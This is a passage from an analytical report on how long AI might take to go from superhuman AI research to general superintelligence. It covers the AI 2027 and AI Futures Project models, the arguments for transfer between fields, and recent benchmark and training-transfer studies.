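For the second of these steps, the outsiders expected less work than Kokotajlo and Lifland did (11.5 human-only years rather than 19) but thought it would take longer (a year rather than about four months). Taken at face value, their estimates imply that research would run at about 11 times the human pace on average, compared with about 64 times for Kokotajlo and Lifland. If the multipliers in the last step were too high by the same proportion, its median would rise from 58 days to almost eleven months. Three people's answers to two separate questions are weak evidence, but the outsiders disagreed with the forecast about the speed of research, which matters most to the length of the last step. They also saw little chance of the very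 long delays that the formula produces.

### General ability in the December 2025 model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this calculation with a model that simulates an AI company's progress at AI research and then converts research ability into general ability. The new model does not use human-only years or jumps.

The simulation is based on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As effective compute grows, the AI's research taste improves, which leads to more efficient software and raises effective compute again. The chips that the company keeps buying also raise it.

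The model measures research taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher. In Lifland's original median estimate, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median's taste. The model extends this scale upwards, so each further gap of the same size multiplies taste by roughly 3.7 until the AI approaches an assumed limit. A SIAR, three gaps above the median, would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste. Answers from a survey with 12 respondents implied that a standard deviation is worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. This supports the scale within the human range, but doesn't show whether the pattern continues above the best human.

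The model does not simulate general ability separately. It counts an AI as TED-AI once its research taste is a chosen number of gaps above a SAR's, and as ASI after some further gaps. If the number for TED-AI is one, the model dates TED-AI to when the AI has 3.7 times the best human researcher's taste, and assumes that by then it can also draft contracts and plan military campaigns as well as the top experts. Its developers call this translation from research ability to general ability "very rough".

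The new milestones separate breadth from depth more cleanly than AI 2027 did. The gap between SAR and TED-AI is almost entirely one of breadth, and the gap between TED-AI and ASI is one of depth. Some gap between SAR and TED-AI makes sense because an AI could automate AI research while still being worse than people at tasks such as interpreting images, but a TED-AI must have overcome almost every such weakness.

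In Lifland's median case, each doubling of effective compute produces roughly a quarter of a doubling in research taste. One gap is a factor of 3.7 in research taste, so closing it takes between seven and eight doublings of effective compute, or roughly a 200-fold increase. If the estimated distance to TED-AI is off by one gap, the effective compute needed for every later milestone shifts by the same factor.

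This makes breadth more important than in AI 2027's calculation. AI 2027 assumed such rapid acceleration that an additional gap added only days or weeks. In the new model's median case, better research taste alone doesn't make progress accelerate, so an additional gap adds much more time. When a sensitivity analysis varied the new model's inputs one at a time, the number of gaps between SAR and TED-AI was among those that could stretch the time from automated coding to ASI beyond six and a half years. That time was also very sensitive to how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows.

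How long the takeoff lasts also depends on when it begins. The AI Futures Project expects companies' computing power to grow more slowly in the 2030s, so a later takeoff gets less help from new chips. When one reader changed an assumption about how soon AI would automate coding, the forecast time from automated coding to ASI rose from 2.7 years to more than four.

With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that AI would get from automated coding to ASI within a year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on the design and production of chips. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment and wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on the date of automated coding. He expected little evidence on takeoff speed in the following year.

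These figures cover the whole takeoff, and the AI Futures Project has not published a new median for the step from SIAR to ASI. The closest substitute comes from two medians that Lifland gave AXRP, 1.25 years from automated coding to TED-AI and two years from automated coding to superintelligence. Medians don't subtract exactly, but these suggest that he expects the step from TED-AI to superintelligence to take about nine months. That step starts at a different point from AI 2027's last step, so the nine months can't be compared with the old figure of two months.

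These numbers can't be checked against other modellers' forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as a single skill, so it forecasts when AI will automate AI research but not the time from SAR to ASI. The AI Futures Project's model can cover that period because it includes a phase in which superhuman research taste speeds up research further.

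### Changes in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised the model in 2026. Two of the changes affect the predicted time after research automation, one by lengthening it and the other by shortening it.

The first version of the model assumed that a company benefits from a better algorithm as soon as it discovers one. In practice, most discoveries help only after the company has trained a new system with them. The revised model simulates these training runs, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The last step in AI 2027 takes 58 days, which would leave time for few long training runs.

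The other change concerns research taste. P-Zero Research, which was preparing an evaluation of AI systems' research taste, shared preliminary results with the AI Futures Project. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had performed about as well as human experts on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves with effective compute by about a tenth, which means that an AI needs about 9% fewer doublings of effective compute to gain one gap. He also raised the ratio between the best and the median researcher from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo did not change his estimates because they were already at or above these values.

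The revision lists no change to how the forecast converts research ability into general ability. An evaluation of research taste was unlikely to prompt one, because it tests AI on AI research and not on the other fields an AI must master to become a TED-AI.

Brendan Halstead, whose forecasts first appear in this revision, adjusted the model's results by hand. In a quarter of his simulations, he required the time from automated coding to TED-AI to be at least six months, to allow for delays that a simplified model overlooks, such as stages of research that must happen one after another. He also limited very long takeoffs, because AI would eventually speed up chip production. Each simulation was equally likely to have a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum.

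## Why skill at AI research is expected to carry over to other fields

Kokotajlo and Lifland justify the half-jump for breadth in one short passage. They write that once an AI is extremely good at AI research, "lots of these skills will transfer to other domains", especially if its makers train it in "environments designed for teaching general skills".

The passage contains two arguments. The first, direct transfer, is that AI research, law and biology require the same abilities, so an AI that is superb at research is already strong at law and biology. The second, construction, is that because the AI is superb at building AI systems, it can build one that excels at law, even if it is a poor lawyer itself. Evidence against one argument may not weaken the other.

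### Direct transfer

The direct-transfer argument has three premises:

1. Superb AI research depends mostly on general abilities, such as planning, judgement under uncertainty and learning from experiments.
2. These abilities work about as well on legal, biological or political problems as on AI.
3. An AI that has them can quickly learn the facts and customs of a new field.

If all three are true, a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) will be strong in every cognitive field soon after reading the textbooks, and will need only a little further improvement to become ASI.

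Lifland's best case for general abilities, which he made on the AXRP podcast, concerns long-horizon agency, the ability to keep making progress on a task with many steps. This includes breaking the problem down, noticing and correcting mistakes, and switching to another approach when the current one isn't working. An AI that improves at this gets better at many different tasks, and at many steps within each task. Lifland therefore suspects that an AI needs fewer new skills to go from tasks that take a person 100 years to tasks that take 500 than to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones. He was discussing coding, though, and admitted that he had trouble turning this intuition into a formally sound argument.

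A SIAR also has to learn a lot from little evidence, because chips for experiments are scarce. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that charismatic people probably picked up their social skills from fewer conversations than others would need, and that a superintelligent AI could do the same. On his account, the AI could start with no social skill, because its ability to learn would carry over. But Alexander was writing about an AI that is already superintelligent in general, while a SIAR has only shown that it can learn a lot from a few experiments on AI.

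The argument fails if a SIAR's judgement consists largely of intuitions about neural networks. A researcher who has watched thousands of training runs may spot a promising one at a glance, but that skill wouldn't help them choose a jury. The argument could also fail if the abilities are general but depend on quick feedback. An AI researcher who is unsure about an idea can run a small experiment and use the result to plan the next. A trial lawyer gets one verdict per case, perhaps a year after choosing a strategy, and the jurors may never explain it. An AI that learned its judgement by running experiments may therefore be poor at making decisions when it can't run them.

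In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo later dismissed most claims about the limits of current methods, because researchers had overcome one supposed limit after another in the past decade. He made an exception for data efficiency and for continual learning, meaning the ability to keep learning on the job. If a company built a SIAR without solving these problems, for instance by giving it an enormous amount of practice at AI research, the SIAR might be slow to learn law from a few hundred cases. Current systems do seem weak at learning on the job. According to Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, frontier models did not improve over 30 playthroughs of the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, and they scored far below expert humans.

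Kokotajlo and Lifland had limited confidence that skill in one area would carry over to a neighbouring one. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), or very close to one. This could happen if great engineers and great scientists share the same ways of planning and of noticing when they are stuck, and differ only in what they know. They gave a 55% chance that the coder would lack some skills because its training had never taught them, and a 30% chance that there would be a deeper obstacle, such as learning methods that need too much data, which would take a scientific advance to remove.

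The forecast of two months for the last step is compatible with these odds, and with considerable doubt about direct transfer, as long as a SIAR can speed up the rest of the work. Coding is much closer to AI research than AI research is to law, but the forecast already allows about 31 human-only years for breadth, compared with a median of 4 for the step from superhuman coder to SAR.

### Construction

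Much of that work would consist of building AI systems for other fields. The construction argument also has three premises:

1. A SIAR is far better than any human at building AI systems, including the training environments they learn from. A training environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring attempts.
2. Every cognitive field has some set of tasks and scores that would make an AI better than the best human if it practised on them enough.
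3. Finding those tasks and scores mainly takes skill at AI research, plus some knowledge of the field that the SIAR can read up on or buy from experts.

A SIAR can therefore produce a superhuman system for any field, or train itself to become one, even if it starts out mediocre there. AlphaGo is a precedent, since its builders could not play Go as well as the champions it beat. But Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so performance was easy to score.

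Kokotajlo and Lifland sketched environments of this kind for teaching research skills to a superhuman coder. The AI might manage a team of coders that has to replicate a paper, or predict the result of an experiment before it runs. If its training data ended six months ago, it could try to name the most promising breakthroughs since then. They concede that correct answers to such tasks are often very hard to get, which could be a huge obstacle. But they argue that a superhuman coder must already have learned some tasks without clear answers, such as writing code that faithfully captures what a scientist wants. The methods that worked for those tasks might work again with some adjustment.

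### How a SIAR might build a trial lawyer

Suppose a company asks its SIAR for an AI that is better in court than any human lawyer. The SIAR has read plenty of law but has never argued a case. It could begin by splitting the job into parts it knows how to score.

| Task | Score | Source of expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Written motions | Whether the cited cases support the claim, and whether the AI predicts the judge's ruling | Rulings published after the AI's training data ends |
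| Cross-examination | Whether the questions expose a fact that a simulated witness is hiding | Trial lawyers, who check that the witness behaves like a real one |
| Closing argument | How many simulated jurors change their vote | Paid mock jurors, whose votes show how real people react |
| Advice on settling | How close the predicted award is to the real one | Court records |
| A whole trial | How often the AI wins when two copies argue a case and then swap sides | Retired judges, who rule on objections and penalise misconduct |

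The motions are the easiest part, because the SIAR can hide the judge's decision, ask the AI lawyer to predict it and check the answer, much as in the exercise with recent research breakthroughs. Cross-examination needs more invention, but the SIAR wrote the witness's secret, so it can tell whether the questions have exposed it.

Existing records don't show the best closing argument for a case. The SIAR could pay several hundred people to watch recorded arguments and vote, then train simulated jurors to vote as they did. The AI lawyer can practise on the simulated jurors millions of times. It will probably find arguments that sway only the simulated jurors, perhaps because of a particular phrase. The SIAR therefore has to keep showing the AI's best arguments to new human jurors and correct the simulation wherever its votes differ from theirs.

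Expert ratings are also limited by what the experts can recognise as good work. An AI that learns to please retired judges may reach the level of the best human lawyers, but the ratings offer little guidance beyond that. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about demonstrations, since people may struggle to produce useful ones for a superhuman system. Contests between copies of the AI help because the opponent improves along with it. The jury must still be realistic, or both copies will get better at using arguments that may not persuade real people.

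After each round of training, the SIAR reads the transcripts of lost cases and looks for skills the AI lawyer didn't learn from the training environment. If the lawyer keeps questioning a hostile witness after it should have stopped, the SIAR can add witnesses who do more damage the longer they talk. It could also redesign the learning method so that the lawyer learns more from each case.

Finally, the company would want to test the result against people. Suppose the best human trial lawyer beats the median one in 75% of mock trials with evenly balanced cases, or odds of 3 to 1. The doubled-gap rule, measured in odds, would then require an ASI to beat the best lawyer at 9 to 1, or in 90% of trials. A hundred mock trials would measure the AI's success rate to within about six percentage points and, at twelve jurors per trial, would require 1,200 jurors. If ten leading lawyers each argued one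 case a day, the trials would take two weeks, about a quarter of the 58 days that AI 2027 allows for the whole last step.

The AI could be good enough before anyone tests it, and the company could test systems for many professions at once. But the SIAR still needs the human jurors during training, and each round with them takes days, no matter how fast it thinks.

### Where construction could fail

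The weakest premise is that every field has tasks and scores that lead to superhuman skill. In the example, the result depends on whether simulated jurors are close enough to real ones, which a SIAR's skill at AI research doesn't guarantee. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in maths and coding came from letting models learn from fast, verifiable feedback on their own attempts. They say the key question is how widely this approach generalises. An AI can quickly find out whether a change to its own training helped, but feedback in biology may be slower, noisier or more expensive.

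Designing the environment may also require some of the expertise it is meant to produce. For example, good trial lawyers often win by not asking a question. A SIAR that didn't know this might reward the lawyer it was training for asking as many questions as possible, and the experts it hired might not think to mention something they do by habit. A SIAR with good general judgement would notice such gaps sooner, so some direct transfer of skill from AI research would make the environment easier to build.

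Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses about teaching research skills to an AI coder give a rough idea of how long other fields might take. They thought human engineers would need 1 to 4 years to build and test the new environments if training on them took no more computing power than before. If it took more, or if the obstacle was scientific, they guessed 2 to 15 years. Suppose there are 50 other fields, each takes two human-only years, and the company deals with them one after another. The total would be 100 human-only years, or about five months at a constant progress multiplier of 250. At 15 human-only years per field, the work would take three years. Many fields would share tools and methods, which could make the total much smaller. These totals leave out delays such as the wait for human jurors.

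The two arguments also predict different patterns of progress. With direct transfer, an AI would improve in most fields at about the same time, including fields nobody had trained it for. With construction, superhuman systems would appear first in the fields that are easiest to score, and the last step would be complete only when the hardest field to score had one too. A company that relied on construction could also decide not to build a superhuman persuader, but direct transfer would produce one even if the company did not want it. AI 2027 depicts something closer to direct transfer, since Agent-5 learns office politics from the company's messages without any special training.

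### Inferring breadth from past progress

Tom Davidson, who studies the transition to advanced AI at Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion by extrapolating from past progress. His model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts when AI can do all the work of AI research. He then estimates how much progress software improvements alone would produce in one year, measured in years of progress at the recent pace. He gives about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

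AI went from GPT-2, which could barely keep a paragraph coherent, to ChatGPT in three years, and to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in another three. Davidson reasons that if AI systems make a similar leap after matching top experts in every part of AI research, they will be "significantly superhuman in many broad domains".

This is a reasonable inference if progress stays as broad as it has been. GPT-2's successors improved at law, medicine and programming together, partly because their makers trained them on text about many subjects and wanted to sell a general product. A company in the middle of a takeoff might focus mostly on AI research instead. Davidson's model doesn't show whether progress would stay broad, because it tracks only effective compute. He lists as limitations that it leaves out specific capabilities and the ways AIs would improve software, such as generating training data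 or designing new algorithms. His conclusion also covers only "many" domains, while ASI has to excel in virtually all of them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise assume that general ability improves alongside research ability, both in AI 2027's forecast and in their newer model.

### Whether AI research or general work comes first

How much a SIAR can do in other fields on its first day also depends on what AI could do before it arrived. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will not automate science first and everything else afterwards. They contend that most of a researcher's job requires abilities other than abstract reasoning, which current models are good at. An AI would also have to operate ordinary software, interpret images, coordinate with colleagues, stay coherent over long projects and often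 handle equipment. By the time it can do all this, they expect it to be able to do most other jobs too.

Their main example is the medical scientist. They took 14 of the job's tasks from O*NET, an American database of occupations, and judged that an AI could do only six of them by abstract reasoning alone. Those six include writing articles and grant applications, but not preparing tissue samples or planning studies. Only one of the five most important tasks qualified. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations, and it classified much of the work as requiring physical presence or complex use of a computer.

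The example is a poor guide to AI research, which doesn't involve handling toxic materials or preparing tissue. Alex Oettl of Georgia Tech, in the presentation *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026), contrasted drug discovery and chip design, which involve physical testing, with software development, where almost every stage takes place on a computer and an AI can therefore repeat the whole cycle thousands of times. Erdil and Barnett's point about laboratory work mostly doesn't apply to AI research, though their point about long projects and coordination still does.

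Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research needs a broad set of abilities, and add that these would transfer to other fields. They still expect companies to automate it early, because they have strong incentives to do so, data is easy to obtain and the work relies on cognitive skills. Chan and colleagues also think that AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it has many clear measures of success and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

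The two sides also disagree about incentives. Erdil and Barnett estimate that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so an AI company should earn more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating research. They add that much of the value of a company's research goes to others. That is less true of an AI company that keeps a better training method secret and uses it to overtake its competitors. The company can also use each improvement in its own research without first finding a customer.

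So far, AI seems to be automating coding, at least, before most other work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Oettl finds early signs that AI is changing employment, but no mass automation. If general work had to be automated first, we would expect more of it to be automated by now. But coding is only part of AI research, and Erdil and Barnett's claim is about the whole job. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

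### What the order implies for the last step

If Erdil and Barnett are right, the last step would begin late and take almost no time, because AI would already be doing most cognitive jobs before any company had a SIAR. AI would have few kinds of work left to learn, and if research draws on the same abilities as other work, an AI that became far better than humans at research would probably become far better at the rest too. People would also have been warned, since Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of automation to have displaced workers on a large scale and changed public opinion before the last step.

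In Kokotajlo and Lifland's account, the last step starts early and is short. This requires AI research to be different enough from other work that companies automate it first, but similar enough that the skill carries over. These requirements are in some tension. Strong incentives explain an early start without making transfer any less likely. But if AI research comes early because it offers plentiful data and quick experiments, the methods that produced a SIAR may work less well in fields that offer neither. Both requirements can still be met, since AI research and law might need the same broad abilities, with AI mastering research first because it has more practice material. Even so, evidence that AI research is exceptionally easy to automate should make us less confident that the other fields will follow within weeks.

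Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, allow that the last step could be long, because AI could become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics and cyber operations, long before it is superhuman in general. AI research could be another such field, since its results also come quickly and can be checked. A company might then have a SIAR for years while its AI lawyers were still worse than good human ones at jury trials, because nobody had found a reliable way to score their performance in court.

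Even if the last step takes a long time, it could be dangerous from the start. Alexander expects hacking to be one of the first AI skills to matter in international politics, because it is close to coding and requires no laboratory. A SIAR might therefore be able to break into a government's computers long before it could persuade that government's officials.

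## What current AI systems show about transfer between fields

No company has built a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), so nobody can observe whether one goes on to master law or biology. Researchers can study the simpler question of whether existing models that get better in one field also get better in others.

### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one test usually do well on the rest. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, rank the same models. Two benchmarks have a rank correlation of 1 if they put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on a second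 maths test.

Factor analysis looks for one hidden score per model that explains as much of the variation in all the results as possible. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and a single factor explained 75% of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a related method on a more varied set of tests, from graduate-level science questions to operating a computer, and one factor explained about half of the variation. In people, a single factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in cognitive test scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

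Epoch AI also found a smaller second factor. Models at one end were strong at agentic tasks, in which an AI operates software over many steps, and relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models at that end were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five at the other end were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". The factor was only borderline significant, and the remaining factors looked like noise.

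There is weak evidence that the common factor is getting weaker and models are becoming more specialised. Krakauer tracked scores on four benchmarks over time. One factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The evidence is weak because four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so one factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random, and often more than half.

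None of these correlations shows that skill in one field causes skill in another. Suppose a company trains each year's model on more code and more legal documents than the last, and that training on code doesn't improve legal skill or vice versa. Each new model would still beat its predecessor at both coding and law, so the two sets of scores would correlate without any transfer. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to show higher correlations, because newer models with more training compute beat older ones at almost everything. Krakauer adds that companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which could give the models the same strengths.

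Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance at every task, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at many tasks at once only because customers want many abilities and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

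If a company put nearly all its effort into AI research for a year during the last step, its AI would keep improving at law in a deep world but not in a contingent one. In a contingent world, the company could still have its SIAR build the missing skills one field at a time, but it couldn't count on AI research alone to produce any of them.

### Training in one field and testing in others

Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by training a model further in a single field and testing it in other fields before and after. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

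Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics only. One copy learned by reinforcement learning and another by imitating correct solutions from a stronger model. The table shows some of their results as percentages.

| Test | Subject | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
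|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Practice at mathematics made the first copy better at programming and science, but it gained less than 3 percentage points in medicine and less than 1 in following instructions. The second copy learned nearly as much mathematics by imitation but got worse at three of the five other tasks in the table. Huan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested more than 20 published reasoning models. Most of the models that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields, though those trained by reinforcement learning transferred them better than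 the rest.

The very large gain in planning probably isn't all transfer. Huan and colleagues started from a model not yet trained to answer questions, and both training methods raised its planning score by a similar amount. Much of the gain may have come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found less transfer. They took a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that had already learned to reason, and trained three copies on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on coding and one on questions that depend on knowledge of other subjects. None of the three improved significantly overall outside its own field. The maths copy gained 3.1 percentage points in mathematics and lost 1.8 across everything else. It improved at coding but got worse at a group of tests that covered law, finance, medicine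 and fact-checking. A different model given the same maths training gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with the models their developers had started from. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in coding, and lost 0.3 on the knowledge tests. Some of these knowledge scores are hard to interpret. One starting model got only 3% of the questions right on a medical test with three answer options, where guessing would have got a third right, presumably because it didn't give its answers in a form that could be scored.

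The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since both found that training on mathematics helps with coding and does little for medicine. Huan and colleagues' larger gains may come partly from starting with a raw model, which had more basic habits left to learn.

A more recent paper, *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), compared different rewards as well as different practice tasks. The researchers trained copies of a model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised competition mathematics, and a program checked its answers. Another practised ordinary chat requests, and a reward model scored its responses by what people tend to prefer.

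| Test | Before | After maths training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Conversation (wins against an older GPT-4) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

The maths copy got much better at programming, although the problems it trained on contained almost no code. It also improved in conversation, but much less than the chat copy, which matched it at mathematics and programming. Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap in conversation. Yin and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many of these questions, from many subjects, and it won only 65% of the conversation comparisons.

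Transfer therefore seems to run more easily from loosely defined tasks to checkable ones than the other way round. Similarly, Hu and colleagues' knowledge-trained copy improved significantly at mathematics, though it oddly got worse at the knowledge tests. Some checkable fields also transfer better than others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares statistical guarantees about performance instead of raw scores. By that measure, training on mathematics helped in every other area tested, but training on database queries did not help with mathematics.

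This asymmetry counts against direct transfer if a SIAR learns mostly from checkable results, such as whether a change made a training run more efficient. But a SIAR also needs research taste, and many judgements of taste can't be checked against a known answer. If its makers find a way to train taste, the resulting skill might spread to other fields, as the effects of chat training did.

It is also unclear whether these models learned anything new. Yin and colleagues report that 1,000 chat prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and coding. A thousand chats can't teach a model much mathematics, so the training probably helped it use what it had already absorbed from text. The training did change more than the format of the answers, because the share of mathematics problems that the chat copy got wrong through faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20%. But ASI must do more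 than make better use of human knowledge about medicine. It must also learn medicine that humans don't know.

### From one research task to the next

If skill at AI research carries over to law, experience with one AI research task should also help with the next one. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using five AI agents. Each agent worked through nine series of three to five related machine-learning tasks, such as forecasting electricity use or traffic, with 30 minutes per task. In one condition the agent kept its files and work history from task to task, and in the other it started every task from scratch.

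Qin and colleagues measured the quality of the final solution and also the average quality, over the 30 minutes, of the best solution found so far. The average is higher when an agent finds good solutions sooner. Two agents that each find a single 80-point solution have the same final score, but one that finds it after 6 minutes averages 64, while one that takes 15 minutes averages 40.

| Agent | Final score when starting from scratch | Effect of memory on the final score | Effect of memory on the average |
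|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they could draw on earlier tasks, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better ones. A quarter of the way through a task, the agents with memory led those without it by 24 points on average, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

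Most of the benefit of memory came from a quicker or better start. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution about nine minutes earlier with memory, nearly a third of the time available. Once Qin and colleagues corrected for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent still had an advantage, so memory didn't make the agents better at improving a solution.

Qin and colleagues ran another test to find out whether the agents had learned anything about the problems themselves. In this test, an agent could pass on only short written lessons. Some agents received lessons from related tasks and others from an unrelated series. The relevant lessons gave three of the four agents a better first solution but did not reliably improve the final result. Lessons sometimes did harm. For example, one agent followed very specific advice from an earlier task and stayed with a weaker type of model.

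These results count against the idea that an AI researcher turns its experience into general skill, because the tasks in each series were much more like each other than AI research is like law. But the experiment was small, and Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. The strongest agents also did well from scratch, which left less room for memory to help. And the agents learned only by keeping notes and files, whereas a company in a takeoff could use a SIAR's experience to train its next version.

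### Uneven ability in today's models

If one underlying ability determined performance on every task, models that do well at AI research should also do well at other work. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. In some situations, these systems are also more accurate than experts at predicting which research ideas will work, an important part of research taste.

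Paid remote work has proved harder for AI systems. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test based on real freelance projects. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects, worth an average of $600 each. A project counts as automated if human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the developers wanted a better guide to automation than benchmarks that test isolated skills.

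An AI system can excel at mathematics and still do poorly at practical work. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got every question right on AIME 2025, a demanding mathematics competition, as Hu and colleagues note. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on freelance projects, it automated three out of 240 projects, or 1.25%.

Progress has been fast since the index appeared in October 2025, when the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. About eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 automated 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the improvement came from better software around the models, which helps them use tools and keep track of their work. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may do better. But the threshold for TED-AI is 95% of remote jobs, and a job is usually harder to automate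 than a project.

An agent can also score low on whole projects while getting most of the steps right. If a project has ten steps and an agent gets each step right 83% of the time, it completes about 16% of projects. At 95% per step, it would complete 60%. An AI that became somewhat more reliable in general could therefore improve suddenly at many kinds of work. This fits Lifland's argument that the ability to carry out long tasks is useful everywhere.

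Newer models do better on a test of professional work that a computer can check. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. We can't compare these figures directly with the Remote Labor Index, because the tasks and most of the models differ. But the higher scores are what we would expect if AI improves fastest at work that is easy to score.

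The top six models on this test, which come from five companies, each completed between 50 and 56 tasks. One underlying ability would explain the similar scores, but so would competition, if every company pays for training data from the same professions. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in training environments for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skill in one field transferred easily to others.

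### From today's models to a SIAR

The experiments so far suggest modest direct transfer. Training on mathematics improves coding and vice versa, but training on either does little for medicine or law. AI research is broader than solving maths problems because it involves planning, writing and deciding what to try next. Training on it might therefore help with more fields, but none of these experiments trained a model on AI research and then tested it on something else.

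Another reason for caution is that the models in the training experiments were tiny by current standards, and Yin and colleagues trained each 4-billion-parameter copy for about three hours. Larger models might be better at connecting what they learn in different fields, though Hu and colleagues saw signs of the opposite. Their models improved more in the trained field than elsewhere, and this gap was wider in larger models. It also widened during training before levelling off. But Hu and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for a SIAR.

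How well skills transfer between fields may depend more on where the gains come from than on the size of the model. Today's models already contain a great deal of human knowledge about medicine and law, and practice in another field can help them use it. An AI that is already as good as the best lawyers has little left to gain this way, because no text records how a lawyer far better than any human would argue a case. Transfer could therefore become weaker above the human level, which is where the last step begins. It could also become stronger if superhuman research depends on an ability to learn from very little evidence, since that ability would help in every field. Existing models can't show which will happen, because they are not far above the best humans at AI research.

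As its models approach that level, a company could learn more by leaving legal tasks out of the later stages of training and testing each new version in mock trials against human lawyers. If the AI's courtroom skill rose steadily along with its research taste, that would be good evidence for direct transfer. If its courtroom skill stopped rising once it matched the best human lawyers, the company would have to rely on construction.

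The transfer experiments don't test construction, because human researchers chose the training tasks and rewards. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is slightly encouraging for construction, since it suggests that developers can improve their agents at varied work within months. But those agents still fail at five out of six projects that human freelancers have completed. Nobody has shown that an AI could design training that would make them better than the best professionals.

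## Whether other fields need data that AI research does not produce

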